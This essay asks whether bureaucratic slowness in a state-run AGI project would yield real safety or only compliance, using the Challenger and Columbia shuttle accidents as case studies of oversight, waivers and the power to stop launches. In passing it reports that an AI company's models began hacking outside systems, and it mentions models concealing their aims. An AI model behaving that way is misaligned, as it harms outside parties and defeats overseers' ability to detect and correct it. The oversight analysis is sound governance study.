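# Does Bureaucratic Slowness in AI Development Produce Safety or Only Compliance?

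## The claim that bureaucratic delay makes AI development safer

Bureaucracies tend to be slow, and some people who worry about advanced AI see a possible benefit in that. If a government ran or heavily regulated the development of the most capable systems, the work would need more approvals and paperwork and would probably take longer. They hope people would use the extra time to look for dangers and fix them. But the approvals and paperwork could take up the extra time, and the systems could come out late and no safer.

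Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. The companies trying to build AGI also make frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Safety researchers worry that people will misuse such systems, for instance to make weapons, and that a system might pursue aims its makers never intended. Work to prevent the second problem is called alignment. Both dangers can go unnoticed in a model that behaves well in ordinary use, which is why much of the argument depends on testing.

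### What a government-run project would be

Strictly, nationalisation means that the state takes ownership of companies, but several writers who expect state control of AI have something looser in mind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists public-private partnerships and government-led coalitions alongside nationalisation as possible forms of an American "National Project". In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily and to work with the Defense Department roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. *Soft Nationalization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, departs further from the model of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that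 built the first atomic bombs. It argues that the AI industry, with more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, is too unlike nuclear research for that model to apply, and that Washington will take control gradually.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress set up a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) criticised the proposal. American policy has since mostly gone the other way, apart from a 2026 federal order on testing AI models. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's new official term for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,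 2026) described the accord as formalising industry self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president spoke the same day of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Energy Department leads a large federal AI effort, the Genesis Mission, to which agencies had committed over $5 billion by July. But *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that its purpose is to speed up scientific research with AI, across 278 projects.

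People are arguing about an American state-run AGI project before there is one to observe. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. A few months earlier, Adam Thierer had taken the opposite side in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), complaining that every major technological revolution brings the same argument for central control in the name of safety.

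### Friction, compliance and the power to stop

Bureaucratic friction is delay caused by approvals, procurement, clearances and paperwork, whether or not anyone meant it to serve safety. A six-week safety review and a six-week wait for a purchase order are both friction. Compliance means having completed the required steps and documents. An organisation can comply fully and still be dangerous if the required steps don't address what is about to go wrong.

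Independent evaluation is testing or review by people who do not answer to those responsible for schedule and budget. Stop authority is the recognised power of a person or body to halt a launch, release or deployment because of a safety finding. An organisation can have either one without the other, and the September accord is a convenient example. As Mascellino (2026) set out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to four layers:

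- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees to it that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The external auditor is supposed to provide independent evaluation. The board committee comes closest to having the authority to stop a release, but its duty to see problems fixed is weaker than an explicit power to block one, and the accord is voluntary. A company could therefore set up and thoroughly document all four layers and still release a model that its auditor had concerns about.

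### The argument step by step

Few people have written the delay argument out in full. Laid out as a chain, it runs like this:

1. State control adds approvals, clearances and procurement rules.
2. These slow development down.
3. Some of the added time goes into testing.
4. The testing finds dangers that people would otherwise have missed.
5. Someone with authority acts on the findings.

Any of the five can fail, and one failure is enough to lose the benefit.

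**Added procedure.** This is probably the safest of the five assumptions, though a government could choose otherwise. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects "extreme vetting", constant monitoring and restrictions on leaving the project, with the core researchers working inside a SCIF, a secure facility for handling secret information. Those rules would be meant to keep foreign spies from stealing the technology, and wouldn't in themselves lead to more testing. A national project might also cut procedure to attract companies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* includes reduced bureaucracy among the inducements a government might offer them to join.

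In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how centralisation, which means merging the existing projects or closing all but one, would affect the speed of AI development. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) They write that a centralised project would probably be more bureaucratic, and that having fewer projects could reduce innovation. But a merged project could also speed up progress by pooling the computing power now divided among separate companies. Hadshar and Davidson do not find it obvious which effect would be larger.

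Funding supports the same conclusion as computing power. In an online exchange titled *Should we nationalize AI development?*, one participant proposed that a merged state agency could spend a larger share of its time on alignment. Another replied that nationalising could increase investment in AI, because the US government spends about $6 trillion a year while Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends $0.2 trillion. The wartime precedent, the American bomb project, also moved quickly once it began at full scale in December 1941, and it produced working weapons in under four years.

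Other participants in the debate are more confident that merging the companies would slow them down, perhaps a great deal. Some conclude that officials who want to win a technological race, and who expect a merger to slow development, will give the companies contracts and money but leave them separate. If they are right, a government in a hurry would avoid creating the slow, centralised project on which the delay argument rests.

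Delay does not necessarily add time for testing, as the early history of the atomic bomb shows. Aschenbrenner recounts that after Einstein wrote to the president in 1939, the government formed an Advisory Committee on Uranium and then did little. The physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money. Leo Szilard, who had drafted Einstein's letter, believed that official sluggishness set the project back at least a year. In 1941 the committee spent months ignoring a British report that a bomb was inevitable. Aschenbrenner tells the story as a warning about government competence, but the delay also seems to have added no safety, because nobody had a device to examine and the people best able to think about its dangers were waiting for funds.

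An AI project today might wait four months for permission to buy chips. During the wait, its engineers would keep improving the training method for the next model, while the safety team would have the same staff and tests as before. Delay could also reduce the amount of testing if new members of the safety team were waiting for security clearances.

More testing time helps little if the testers are looking in the wrong place, or if the people most likely to spot the problem are outside the organisation. External scrutiny is the examination of safety evidence by people outside both the organisation and its overseers, such as academics, journalists, legislators and rival experts. State control could weaken this scrutiny. Competition gives companies some reason to scrutinise each other's systems and publish safety research, if only to look more responsible than their rivals. Hadshar and Davidson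 point out that a single project would leave fewer people with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. Classification, which legally restricts information to people with a security clearance and a need to know, would reduce their number further.

Chessen and Martell would rather copy the Apollo programme, which was public and civilian-led, than the Manhattan Project, which was secret and military. They mostly want to earn public trust and spread the technology through the economy. But openness would also let outside experts check the project's claims. It need not mean a smaller effort, since by their figures each programme cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP a year, the equivalent of $100 billion today.

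A warning has to reach someone who is able and willing to stop the work. Basu writes that on the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is accurate, people inside the company noticed a problem early enough to act, and it is unclear what a longer testing period would have added.

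Supporters of a single project can argue that its researchers would be able to stop and study anything alarming, such as early signs that a model was concealing its aims, without a competitor releasing first. That is plausible, but the project would need leaders who deliberately keep that option open. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) therefore makes the flexibility to turn away from rapid development one of its priorities.

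### An illustration with invented numbers

A small formula makes it easier to see how testing and authority depend on each other. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities for an AI project:

risk averted = *h* × *d* × *a*

Here *h* is the chance that the system contains a serious hidden hazard, *d* is the chance that testing finds it in time, and *a* is the chance that someone with authority then acts on the finding. The formula assumes that acting always removes the hazard completely, which is optimistic.

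Suppose that *h* is 0.10, *d* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.25. Their product is 0.010, so testing lowers the project's chance of disaster by one percentage point, from 10 percent to 9 percent. The table keeps *h* at 0.10 and varies *d* and *a*.

| Situation | *d* | *a* | Risk averted | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| More time, spent on relevant tests | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.085 |
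| Original time, stronger authority to act | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.030 | 0.070 |
| Both changes | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Perfect testing, weak authority | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

With these inputs, perfect testing averts less risk in an organisation that ignores three out of four warnings than mediocre testing does in one that acts on three out of four. Better testing would matter more with different inputs. An organisation that nearly always acts (*a* = 0.9) but seldom finds anything (*d* = 0.1) averts 0.009. Doubling *d* increases that to 0.018, while raising *a* to 1 increases it only to 0.010. The more valuable improvement depends on where an organisation is weak, so "give them more time" cannot be good advice for every organisation.

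In the formula, extra time affects only *d*, and only if somebody uses that time to run tests that could reveal the hazard in question. Waiting in a procurement queue for four months, or even four years, leaves *d* at 0.4 and the averted risk at 0.010. Testing for the wrong thing also leaves both numbers unchanged, although it produces more documentation. Delay can therefore yield compliance without safety.

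The model is too simple in at least two ways. First, it treats *d* and *a* as separate, although good evidence is harder to ignore than a vague worry. If an extra month lets testers turn a suspicion into a demonstration, it also raises *a*, which may be the best argument for delay. Friction could also lower *a*, because a manager who has already lost half a year to approvals may be less willing to lose another month over a test result. Second, the model holds *h* fixed. A merged project with several companies' computing power might build a more capable system than any of them would have built alone, and more could go wrong with that system.

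### Rivals, and what a lead is for

The formula also leaves out other AI developers. If a careful project slows down, a less careful one may finish first. In the invented numbers above, the extra testing time lowered the risk of disaster by 0.005, from 0.015 to 0.010. If the delay also adds 0.005 to the chance that a careless rival causes an equally bad disaster, it produces no net gain in safety.

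In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson offer another version of the racing objection. They argue that the most important period for safety comes late, between human-level AI and AI far beyond it. A pause would be most valuable then, but a country is in a position to pause only if its rivals are well behind. A larger American lead over China would weaken the pressure to race and leave more time to stop later, so speeding up American development early could, "somewhat paradoxically" in their words, reduce racing. On this view, untargeted friction uses up the lead, years in advance, on systems that may have little in common with the ones that will need testing.

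Aschenbrenner reasons similarly, so *Situational Awareness* gives little support to the delay argument even though it predicts a government project. Aschenbrenner wants the state involved to protect the technology from theft, provide a trustworthy chain of command and win the race. Whoever runs the project will have "to build AGI, and to build it fast". The West may want to use some of its lead to solve safety problems, which competing companies would have trouble agreeing to do. In an example from the chapter, measurements of a model's alignment look ambiguous, and delaying the next training run by three months would give more confidence. Then intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner compares making such choices to fighting a war and doubts that years of careful evaluations and safety standards, pushed through a bureaucracy, could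 cope with them, but also admits to having no confidence that a government project would handle them well.

One difficulty with the plan to go fast now and pause later is that the lead may never materialise. China could respond to an American merger by centralising its own effort, trying harder to steal the models, or blockading Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made. Chessen and Martell think that a Manhattan-style programme could contribute to a race that the United States might lose, because success depends partly on power stations and data centres, and China builds very quickly. They cite China's plans for 150 new nuclear reactors between 2020 and 2035, and a yearly expansion in power generation five times that of the United States.

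The other difficulty is that somebody has to decide to use the lead to slow down. Forethought also warns that if a government has centralised AI development to beat China, slowing down at the crucial moment may become politically harder, even with a comfortable lead. Racing ahead in order to pause later therefore depends on *a* being high when the pressure to continue is greatest. An organisation without working authority to stop development gains little from a lead, just as it gains little from a long testing period.

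A reader objected that Forethought's note had missed the most important consideration, that a single project would slow progress enormously. In reply, Davidson conceded that the note had counted slowness as a point against centralising. Davidson took the reader to mean that slower progress would buy more time to solve alignment, and called that position reasonable without adopting it, but does not favour bureaucracy that slows things down and lowers competence "in a non-targeted way", because competent choices about which risks to work on will matter so much during the transition.

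The two sides disagree about whether safety work is short of calendar time or competent attention. If time is scarce, even pointless delay has some value, because alignment researchers elsewhere keep working while the project fills in forms. This argument is better than the usual one, which assumes that a slow organisation will spend its spare time on testing. It still requires that the outside researchers have models similar enough to the secret ones to learn from, and that the project adopt what they find. If competent attention is scarce, bureaucracy makes the shortage worse, because the experts needed for safety work also have to sit through the approvals.

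Hadshar and Davidson's best guess, which they hold loosely, is that centralising would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. They put more weight on differences within each category than on the choice between one project and several. They list poorly targeted regulation that wastes time and safety resources without preventing anything as one of the bad outcomes in a world of several projects. They would also like people to explore arrangements such as a rule that companies must get a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable AI. That rule would also cause delay, but the central body could refuse approval.

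## The Challenger and Columbia shuttle accidents

NASA ran the kind of approval system for its space shuttle that a central AI body might one day operate. Before every launch, the contractors and managers responsible for each major part had to certify in writing that it was ready, and several people could refuse approval. NASA still lost two shuttles, each with seven people aboard, to faults that its engineers had been recording for years. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on February 1, 2003. Investigators published the memos, test results and testimony behind both losses, so readers can follow each fault through a long safety procedure and see where people stopped treating it as a danger.

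### The joint between the booster segments

Two solid-fuel rocket boosters supplied most of the shuttle's thrust at take-off. Morton Thiokol, a contractor in Utah, built them out of steel segments, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama managed the work. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, published in June 1986, attributed the loss of *Challenger* to a failed seal between the two lower segments of the right-hand booster and found no sign that any other part of the shuttle had contributed.

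At each joint, the rim of one segment fitted into a slot in the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, circled the booster and closed the gap. A layer of putty lay between the rings and the burning fuel, and neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings. At ignition, gas pressure would push on the putty, the putty would compress the air behind it, and the air would force the primary ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring behind it was meant to seal the gap in the same way.

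In a 1977 test, engineers filled a case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. They expected the joint to close more tightly, but it opened by as much as 0.052 inches, which could leave the secondary ring with nothing to press against. Engineers called this joint rotation. According to the Rogers Commission, Thiokol doubted that it would cause significant problems, but Marshall's engineers were alarmed. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". Ray also drafted two memos for a superior to sign, in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The commission found no reply to either memo.

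In 1980 NASA listed the joint as "Criticality 1R", meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but that it had a backup. In the same entry, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify the backup once the motor passed about 40 percent of its maximum pressure. After more tests, Marshall removed the R in December 1982, so the joint was no longer classed as having a backup. It now broke a programme rule that such systems must be able to survive a failure, and NASA needed a waiver, or formal permission to fly without meeting a requirement. A headquarters official signed one on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Two other managers told the commission that NASA had approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this. Managers at Marshall still believed that the backup ring would almost always work, and some documents at Marshall and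 Thiokol still listed the joint as 1R.

### How erosion became acceptable

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the second shuttle mission, in November 1981, when it burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring. Nobody mentioned the damage at the top-level review before the next launch.

When erosion appeared again in February 1984, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber. In the laboratory, a ring missing 0.095 inches still held pressure. Marshall therefore concluded in its problem report that erosion need not delay future launches. The calculation was real engineering, but it covered only how much damage a ring could survive if it sealed. It did not address Ray's broader question from 1977, whether the ring would always seal.

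In January 1985 a shuttle sat on the pad through three unusually cold nights and took off with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C). Engineers later found that gas had blown past primary rings and turned the grease behind them black. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". By the top-level review two weeks later, the analysis had been cut to one reference to limited exposure time and redundancy, even though NASA had officially stopped counting on redundancy in that joint more than two years before.

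Thiokol then tested how quickly the rubber ring sprang back when the metal moved away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test. These results were available by June 1985, seven months before the *Challenger* accident.

That same June, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from a booster that had flown in April. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum, because it had never sealed. The secondary O-ring had begun to erode as well. In July, Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that if the same thing happened in a joint between segments, the crew could die. He asked for a dedicated team to solve the problem.

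One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the erosion worse. To test that the rings were in place, workers forced air into the space between them. The air could blow holes in the putty, and at ignition those holes focused hot gas on the rubber. When the test pressure was 50 or 100 pounds per square inch, the joints between segments showed one problem in nine flights. After NASA raised it to 200 pounds, they showed problems on more than half of flights. The nozzle joints had damage on 12 percent of flights at the lowest pressure, 56 percent at 100 pounds and 88 percent at 200. The numbers of flights are small, but witnesses from both Thiokol and NASA told the Rogers Commission that they had understood the connection. They kept the higher pressure because at lower pressures the putty could hide a leaking ring, and a faulty joint might pass the test.

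The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, describes the years of erosion as normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known anomaly as normal because it has not yet caused disaster. The process can be broken into four steps:

1. **Anomaly.** Something happens that the design does not allow.
2. **Analysis.** Engineers work out why it did no serious harm, and how much more of it the machine could stand.
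3. **Accepted risk.** Managers approve further flights on the strength of that analysis.
4. **New baseline.** When the anomaly returns, people compare it with earlier cases instead of with the original design.

A somewhat larger anomaly can then start the cycle again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likened the engineers' growing body of experience to an elastic waistband. Each safe return seemed to support the engineers' analysis.

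All of this could happen without carelessness. Thiokol and Marshall ran tests, wrote reports and held reviews throughout. Vaughan points out that the warnings were harder to interpret at the time than they look now. A flight with a damaged ring might be followed by several without damage, and engineers thought such cold weather was unlikely to return. Every mission also had so many anomalies that one more did not stand out.

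### The readiness review and its waivers

NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four levels. Contractors certified their hardware in writing at Level IV. Project managers at the NASA centres reviewed the certificates at Level III, and Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager, reviewed them at Level II. Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, chaired the Level I review about two weeks before launch. Another meeting took place the day before launch to close any remaining items.

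NASA followed this sequence for *Challenger*. The paperwork from the whole chain was several inches thick, and according to the Rogers Commission it did not mention the O-ring problem.

Yet after the alarming nozzle inspection of June 1985, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, had imposed a formal restriction called a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stood until engineers had fixed the problem or could give sufficient reason to think that it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived it for every flight that followed, six times in a row before *Challenger*. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers. Mulloy testified that a constraint meant that the project had to "address" the problem at the readiness review by showing that recent damage was still within past experience, so the project could use earlier damage to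 justify another launch.

Mulloy had the authority to stop a launch over the boosters and used it, at least on paper. But he was also responsible for readying them for launch, and nobody outside the project checked the reasons for the waivers. The constraint produced a record of a safety decision but no independent evaluation.

*Challenger* was also delayed many times for ordinary reasons. NASA first planned the mission for July 1985, then moved it to November and later to late January (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006, *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident*). NASA postponed it again because of the previous mission's late launch, a bad forecast, and trouble with a hatch handle. None of these delays concerned the O-rings, and nobody used the added months to settle whether cold impaired them. The last few days of delay made the flight more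 dangerous because the weather turned colder. On January 25 the forecast was for rain and temperatures in the mid-sixties Fahrenheit, but by the morning of the 28th the joints were at about 31°F.

### The teleconference on the eve of launch

On the afternoon of January 27, Thiokol's engineers learned that the temperature might fall to about 22°F overnight and be around 26°F at launch. They asked to talk with NASA. At 8:45 that evening, 34 people at Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida joined a conference call.

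Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is stiff and slow to move into a gap. He later told the Rogers Commission that this was like pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. After Boisjoly's explanation, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature on any earlier flight.

The evidence had gaps. Gas had also blown past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F, so temperature was clearly not the only factor, and Boisjoly could not quantify the concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that NASA should not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and is widely quoted as asking whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. He later acknowledged using some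 of those words.

Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the break lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, went over their drawings and photographs again until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided without polling the engineers. Kilminster came back on the line and recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

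Until that break, Thiokol could have stopped the launch. Hardy had said as much, and Mulloy needed Kilminster's written recommendation. Lund told the commission that the company gave way because the burden of proof had been reversed. At earlier reviews Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that night, Lund said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." It could not do so. The boosters had survived every previous flight, so the engineers had no failure to cite and could say only that conditions the next morning would be outside the range of their data.

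The formal procedure didn't get the warning any higher. The Rogers Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. Mulloy did not tell Aldrich about it. His reasons were that no written launch criterion covered joint temperature, no waiver was necessary, and Level III had resolved the matter. But at about 11:30 p.m., minutes after the conference ended, Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the used boosters from the sea. Storms were driving the ships back, and a launch criterion required the two of them to discuss it. They talked about the likely loss of some parachutes, but not the joints, and Aldrich decided to go ahead.

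The commission thought it highly unlikely that the top managers would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Whether the managers broke the rules

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process and, in large part, the managers at Marshall and Thiokol. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the commission believed these managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous, and failed to inform senior officials or act promptly.

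In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that Marshall's managers had largely followed the rules, and that many of the actions that later looked like violations, including the waivers, were NASA's normal way of handling a known risk. The later chapter adds that doing everything the procedure required gave people false assurance that they had done, in Vaughan's words, "everything possible to assure mission safety."

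Mulloy's testimony fits this well, but the record also shows breaches of the rules. NASA required its centres to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall had not reported this one. The 1983 waiver bypassed the board that normally handled such changes, although members of that board signed it. Marshall never entered the 1981 erosion in its problem-tracking system. Some of the rules were also unclear. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, argued during the break that the motor was not qualified to fly below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which hardly changes overnight, so a motor could have met it in almost any weather.

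Other scholars accept much of Vaughan's evidence but explain the evening before the launch differently. Charles Perrow, the sociologist who wrote *Normal Accidents*, objected that the emphasis on culture obscures how managers simply used their power over engineers. Gregory and colleagues apply the psychologist Irving Janis's idea of groupthink, in which a close-knit group suppresses its doubts.

These explanations may suit different periods. Normalization explains the years from 1981 to 1985 well, when most of the engineers thought the erosion was tolerable. It explains the half-hour discussion in Utah less well, because by then the engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal, and their managers, who depended on NASA for the contract, overruled them.

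### What changed during the long stand-down

No shuttle flew again for 32 months while NASA redesigned the booster joint. Engineers added a third O-ring, heaters, and a metal lip that kept the joint from opening, and they replaced the putty with overlapping insulation. The new joint never destroyed a shuttle before the programme ended in 2011. This is a very clear case of delay making something safer. The engineers knew which part had failed and why, they could test a replacement, and everyone agreed that flights would not resume without one.

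The stand-down had other benefits. NASA reviewed every item on its list of critical parts and fixed what it could. It began tracking anomalies over time and let engineers take part in the readiness review at every level. Astronauts joined management and signed the final authorisation to launch.

The new safety office was a much weaker remedy than the new joint. The Rogers Commission had asked for an office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA, independent of the programmes it would check. NASA set up the office at headquarters in July 1986. But the programmes still funded the safety staff at the field centres, who did most of the checking, and the head of the new office had no direct authority over them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found this arrangement still in place.

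In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It recommended central funding, which NASA never introduced. In 1999, after several close calls, NASA appointed a team that found the safety organisation was still not independent enough. The team also warned that the programme was using past success to justify taking more risk.

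Meanwhile, NASA gradually lost some of the real improvements. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld report in *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident* that the shuttle budget lost 40 percent of its purchasing power over a decade. In 1995, the Kraft report called the shuttle mature, recommended cutting back safety and quality checks, and dismissed those who objected as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". NASA then handed most of the work to a single contractor and cut the number of mandatory inspections by more than half. Trend analysis, one of the better results of the stand-down, deteriorated as safety staff left.

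Between the two accidents the shuttle flew 87 missions without a major incident, which made the cuts look reasonable. The reforms also encouraged confidence. Vaughan, who worked on the Columbia board's staff, writes that people at NASA believed so much had changed that the agency was no longer the organisation that had lost *Challenger*.

### Foam

About 82 seconds after *Columbia* took off in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's external fuel tank and struck the front edge of the left wing. The foam came from the left bipod ramp, a wedge of foam near one of the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. It damaged the reinforced carbon panels that protected the wing's edge from the heat of re-entry. During re-entry sixteen days later, hot gas entered through the damage and destroyed the wing.

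The shuttle's designers had allowed for neither falling foam nor burned O-rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam may nevertheless have fallen on every mission, and that it had come off the left bipod ramp on about 10 percent of the flights for which there were usable pictures. The history of the foam losses closely resembled that of the O-ring damage.

| Step | O-rings | Foam |
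|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | Hot gas burns a ring that it should never reach | Foam hits the shuttle and damages heat-shield tiles |
| Analysis | The ring should still have enough rubber to seal | Workers can replace the tiles after landing |
| Accepted risk | Managers approve flights on which they expect some erosion | Managers treat foam as a maintenance matter |
| New baseline | Similar or somewhat worse erosion counts as within experience | New strikes count as "in-family", meaning within experience |

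NASA introduced the "in-family" label after *Challenger* so that people would pay more attention to unfamiliar problems. In a sense it worked, but it also led them to pay less attention to foam, which was labeled "in-family".

A strong warning came in October 2002, when a large piece of foam from the bipod ramp hit one of the boosters. Managers had classed earlier foam losses from that ramp as in-flight anomalies. They gave this one a lower status and set a deadline to address it, then postponed the deadline until after *Columbia*'s flight. Nobody had tested what such a piece would do to the front of a wing.

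By then the foam was one of thousands of accepted exceptions. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld count 4,222 tracked items whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA had granted waivers for 3,222 critical items, and more than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without a review. With so many waivers in place, managers can't have learned much from any one of them. Engineers had tried several repairs to the foam over the years, but none had worked.

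### The requests for pictures of the wing

The engineers who worried about *Columbia* had more than two weeks to act, compared with one evening for those who worried about *Challenger*. Film of the foam strike circulated within NASA the day after launch. Engineers at several centres formed groups without waiting for instructions, and some worked through the weekend. They soon agreed that they needed a picture of the wing, which the Defense Department had the means to take.

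Engineers at Kennedy asked the Defense Department directly for pictures. Programme managers cancelled the request and apologised to the military because the engineers had not used the "proper channels". They also promised to prevent another such breach. The Debris Assessment Team, the engineers studying the strike, then made a request through the engineering directorate at the Johnson Space Center in Houston. Managers asked the team to show a "mandatory need" for pictures but did not explain how it could do so. As in 1986, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, but only the pictures could settle whether the wing was in danger.

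The engineers assessing the debris strike on Columbia had to rely on Crater, a computer model run by the contractor Boeing to estimate debris damage. Boeing applied it to an impact 400 times outside its validated limits. Team members signed off on the result although they had trouble understanding it. They were demoralised by then, and they left a slide about the need for better pictures out of their presentation. A manager condensed the presentation for the Mission Management Team, which ran the flight, into a short spoken summary that omitted the uncertainties.

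Linda Ham, who chaired that team, had repeatedly described foam as a problem for the maintenance crews between flights. A respected expert on heat-shield tiles supported this view but had no particular knowledge of the carbon panels at the front of the wing. Managers also told each other that nothing could be done for the crew even if the damage was serious. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they had reached this belief without studying whether it was true. A rescue or repair might well have failed, but nobody could plan one without knowing that the wing was damaged.

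Ham was also due to manage the launch of the next mission and wanted to avoid delaying it. She was therefore responsible for both assessing the danger and keeping to a schedule that it could disrupt.

Rank affected who spoke up. Engineers at the Langley Research Center had simulated landings with a damaged shuttle, but explained afterwards that people should "stick to their expertise". When Ham asked a meeting whether anyone had anything to add, the debris engineers said nothing.

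The Mission Management Team did not meet on a regular schedule, and it let informal influence and untested opinions settle important questions. Managers held engineers to the rules but were relaxed about following their own, so excess procedure does not fully explain what went wrong. A stricter process might have helped if it had required managers to hear dissent or to explain in writing why they were refusing a request for images.

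### A safety office that the programme paid for

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could halt an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board concluded that the agency did not work this way.

The shuttle programme bought safety services from the field centres. Its managers decided how much checking they needed, and the checkers' jobs depended on the programme paying for it. The programme manager, who was responsible for the shuttle's overall safety, had only one safety employee. At Johnson, one official held four safety roles for the centre, the programme and headquarters, and so had to give an independent assessment of their own work. The safety organisation also lacked the means to run its own detailed analyses, so in meetings its staff could either accept the programme's figures or argue with colleagues who had better information.

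Headquarters safety staff signed the certificate that cleared each flight, but their signature gave them less authority to stop a launch than it appeared to. The readiness review worked by consensus, and the Columbia board thought that collecting everybody's signature in effect left nobody accountable. Safety representatives were absent from the 1986 teleconference about Challenger, but they attended the meetings about Columbia's foam strike, where they listened and agreed.

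Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how a NASA safety panel lost its independence without anyone abolishing that independence. NASA created the panel in 1981 to review new hazards, and drew its members and chair from the safety organisations. The shuttle programme then asked to send a few advisers, who after some years became members and began to lead. By 2000 the programme office was responsible for the panel, its staff outnumbered the safety engineers, and one of them chaired it, against NASA's own rules. The panel could now review only "out-of-family" problems, which excluded foam. Someone also proposed taking away the safety engineers' votes, but dropped the idea after an uproar. Throughout, NASA could still show that it had a safety panel that met and reviewed hazards.

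In 1985, an outside panel of advisers told NASA to stop treating the shuttle as a routine vehicle. But Vaughan notes that the outsiders inspected only occasionally and relied on NASA's engineers to identify serious problems. The internal safety staff had more access but less independence, so neither group was well placed to challenge a risk that the engineers had already classed as minor.

In 2002 a task force proposed that every launch require approval from three parties, one of them an independent safety body that could stop any flight. *Columbia* launched the following January without such a body in place. The board that investigated the loss of *Columbia* wanted NASA to go further and create a separately funded technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. This authority would be in charge of the safety requirements, and only it could waive them. The idea came partly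 from the Navy's submarine programme.

### Schedule pressure and budget cuts

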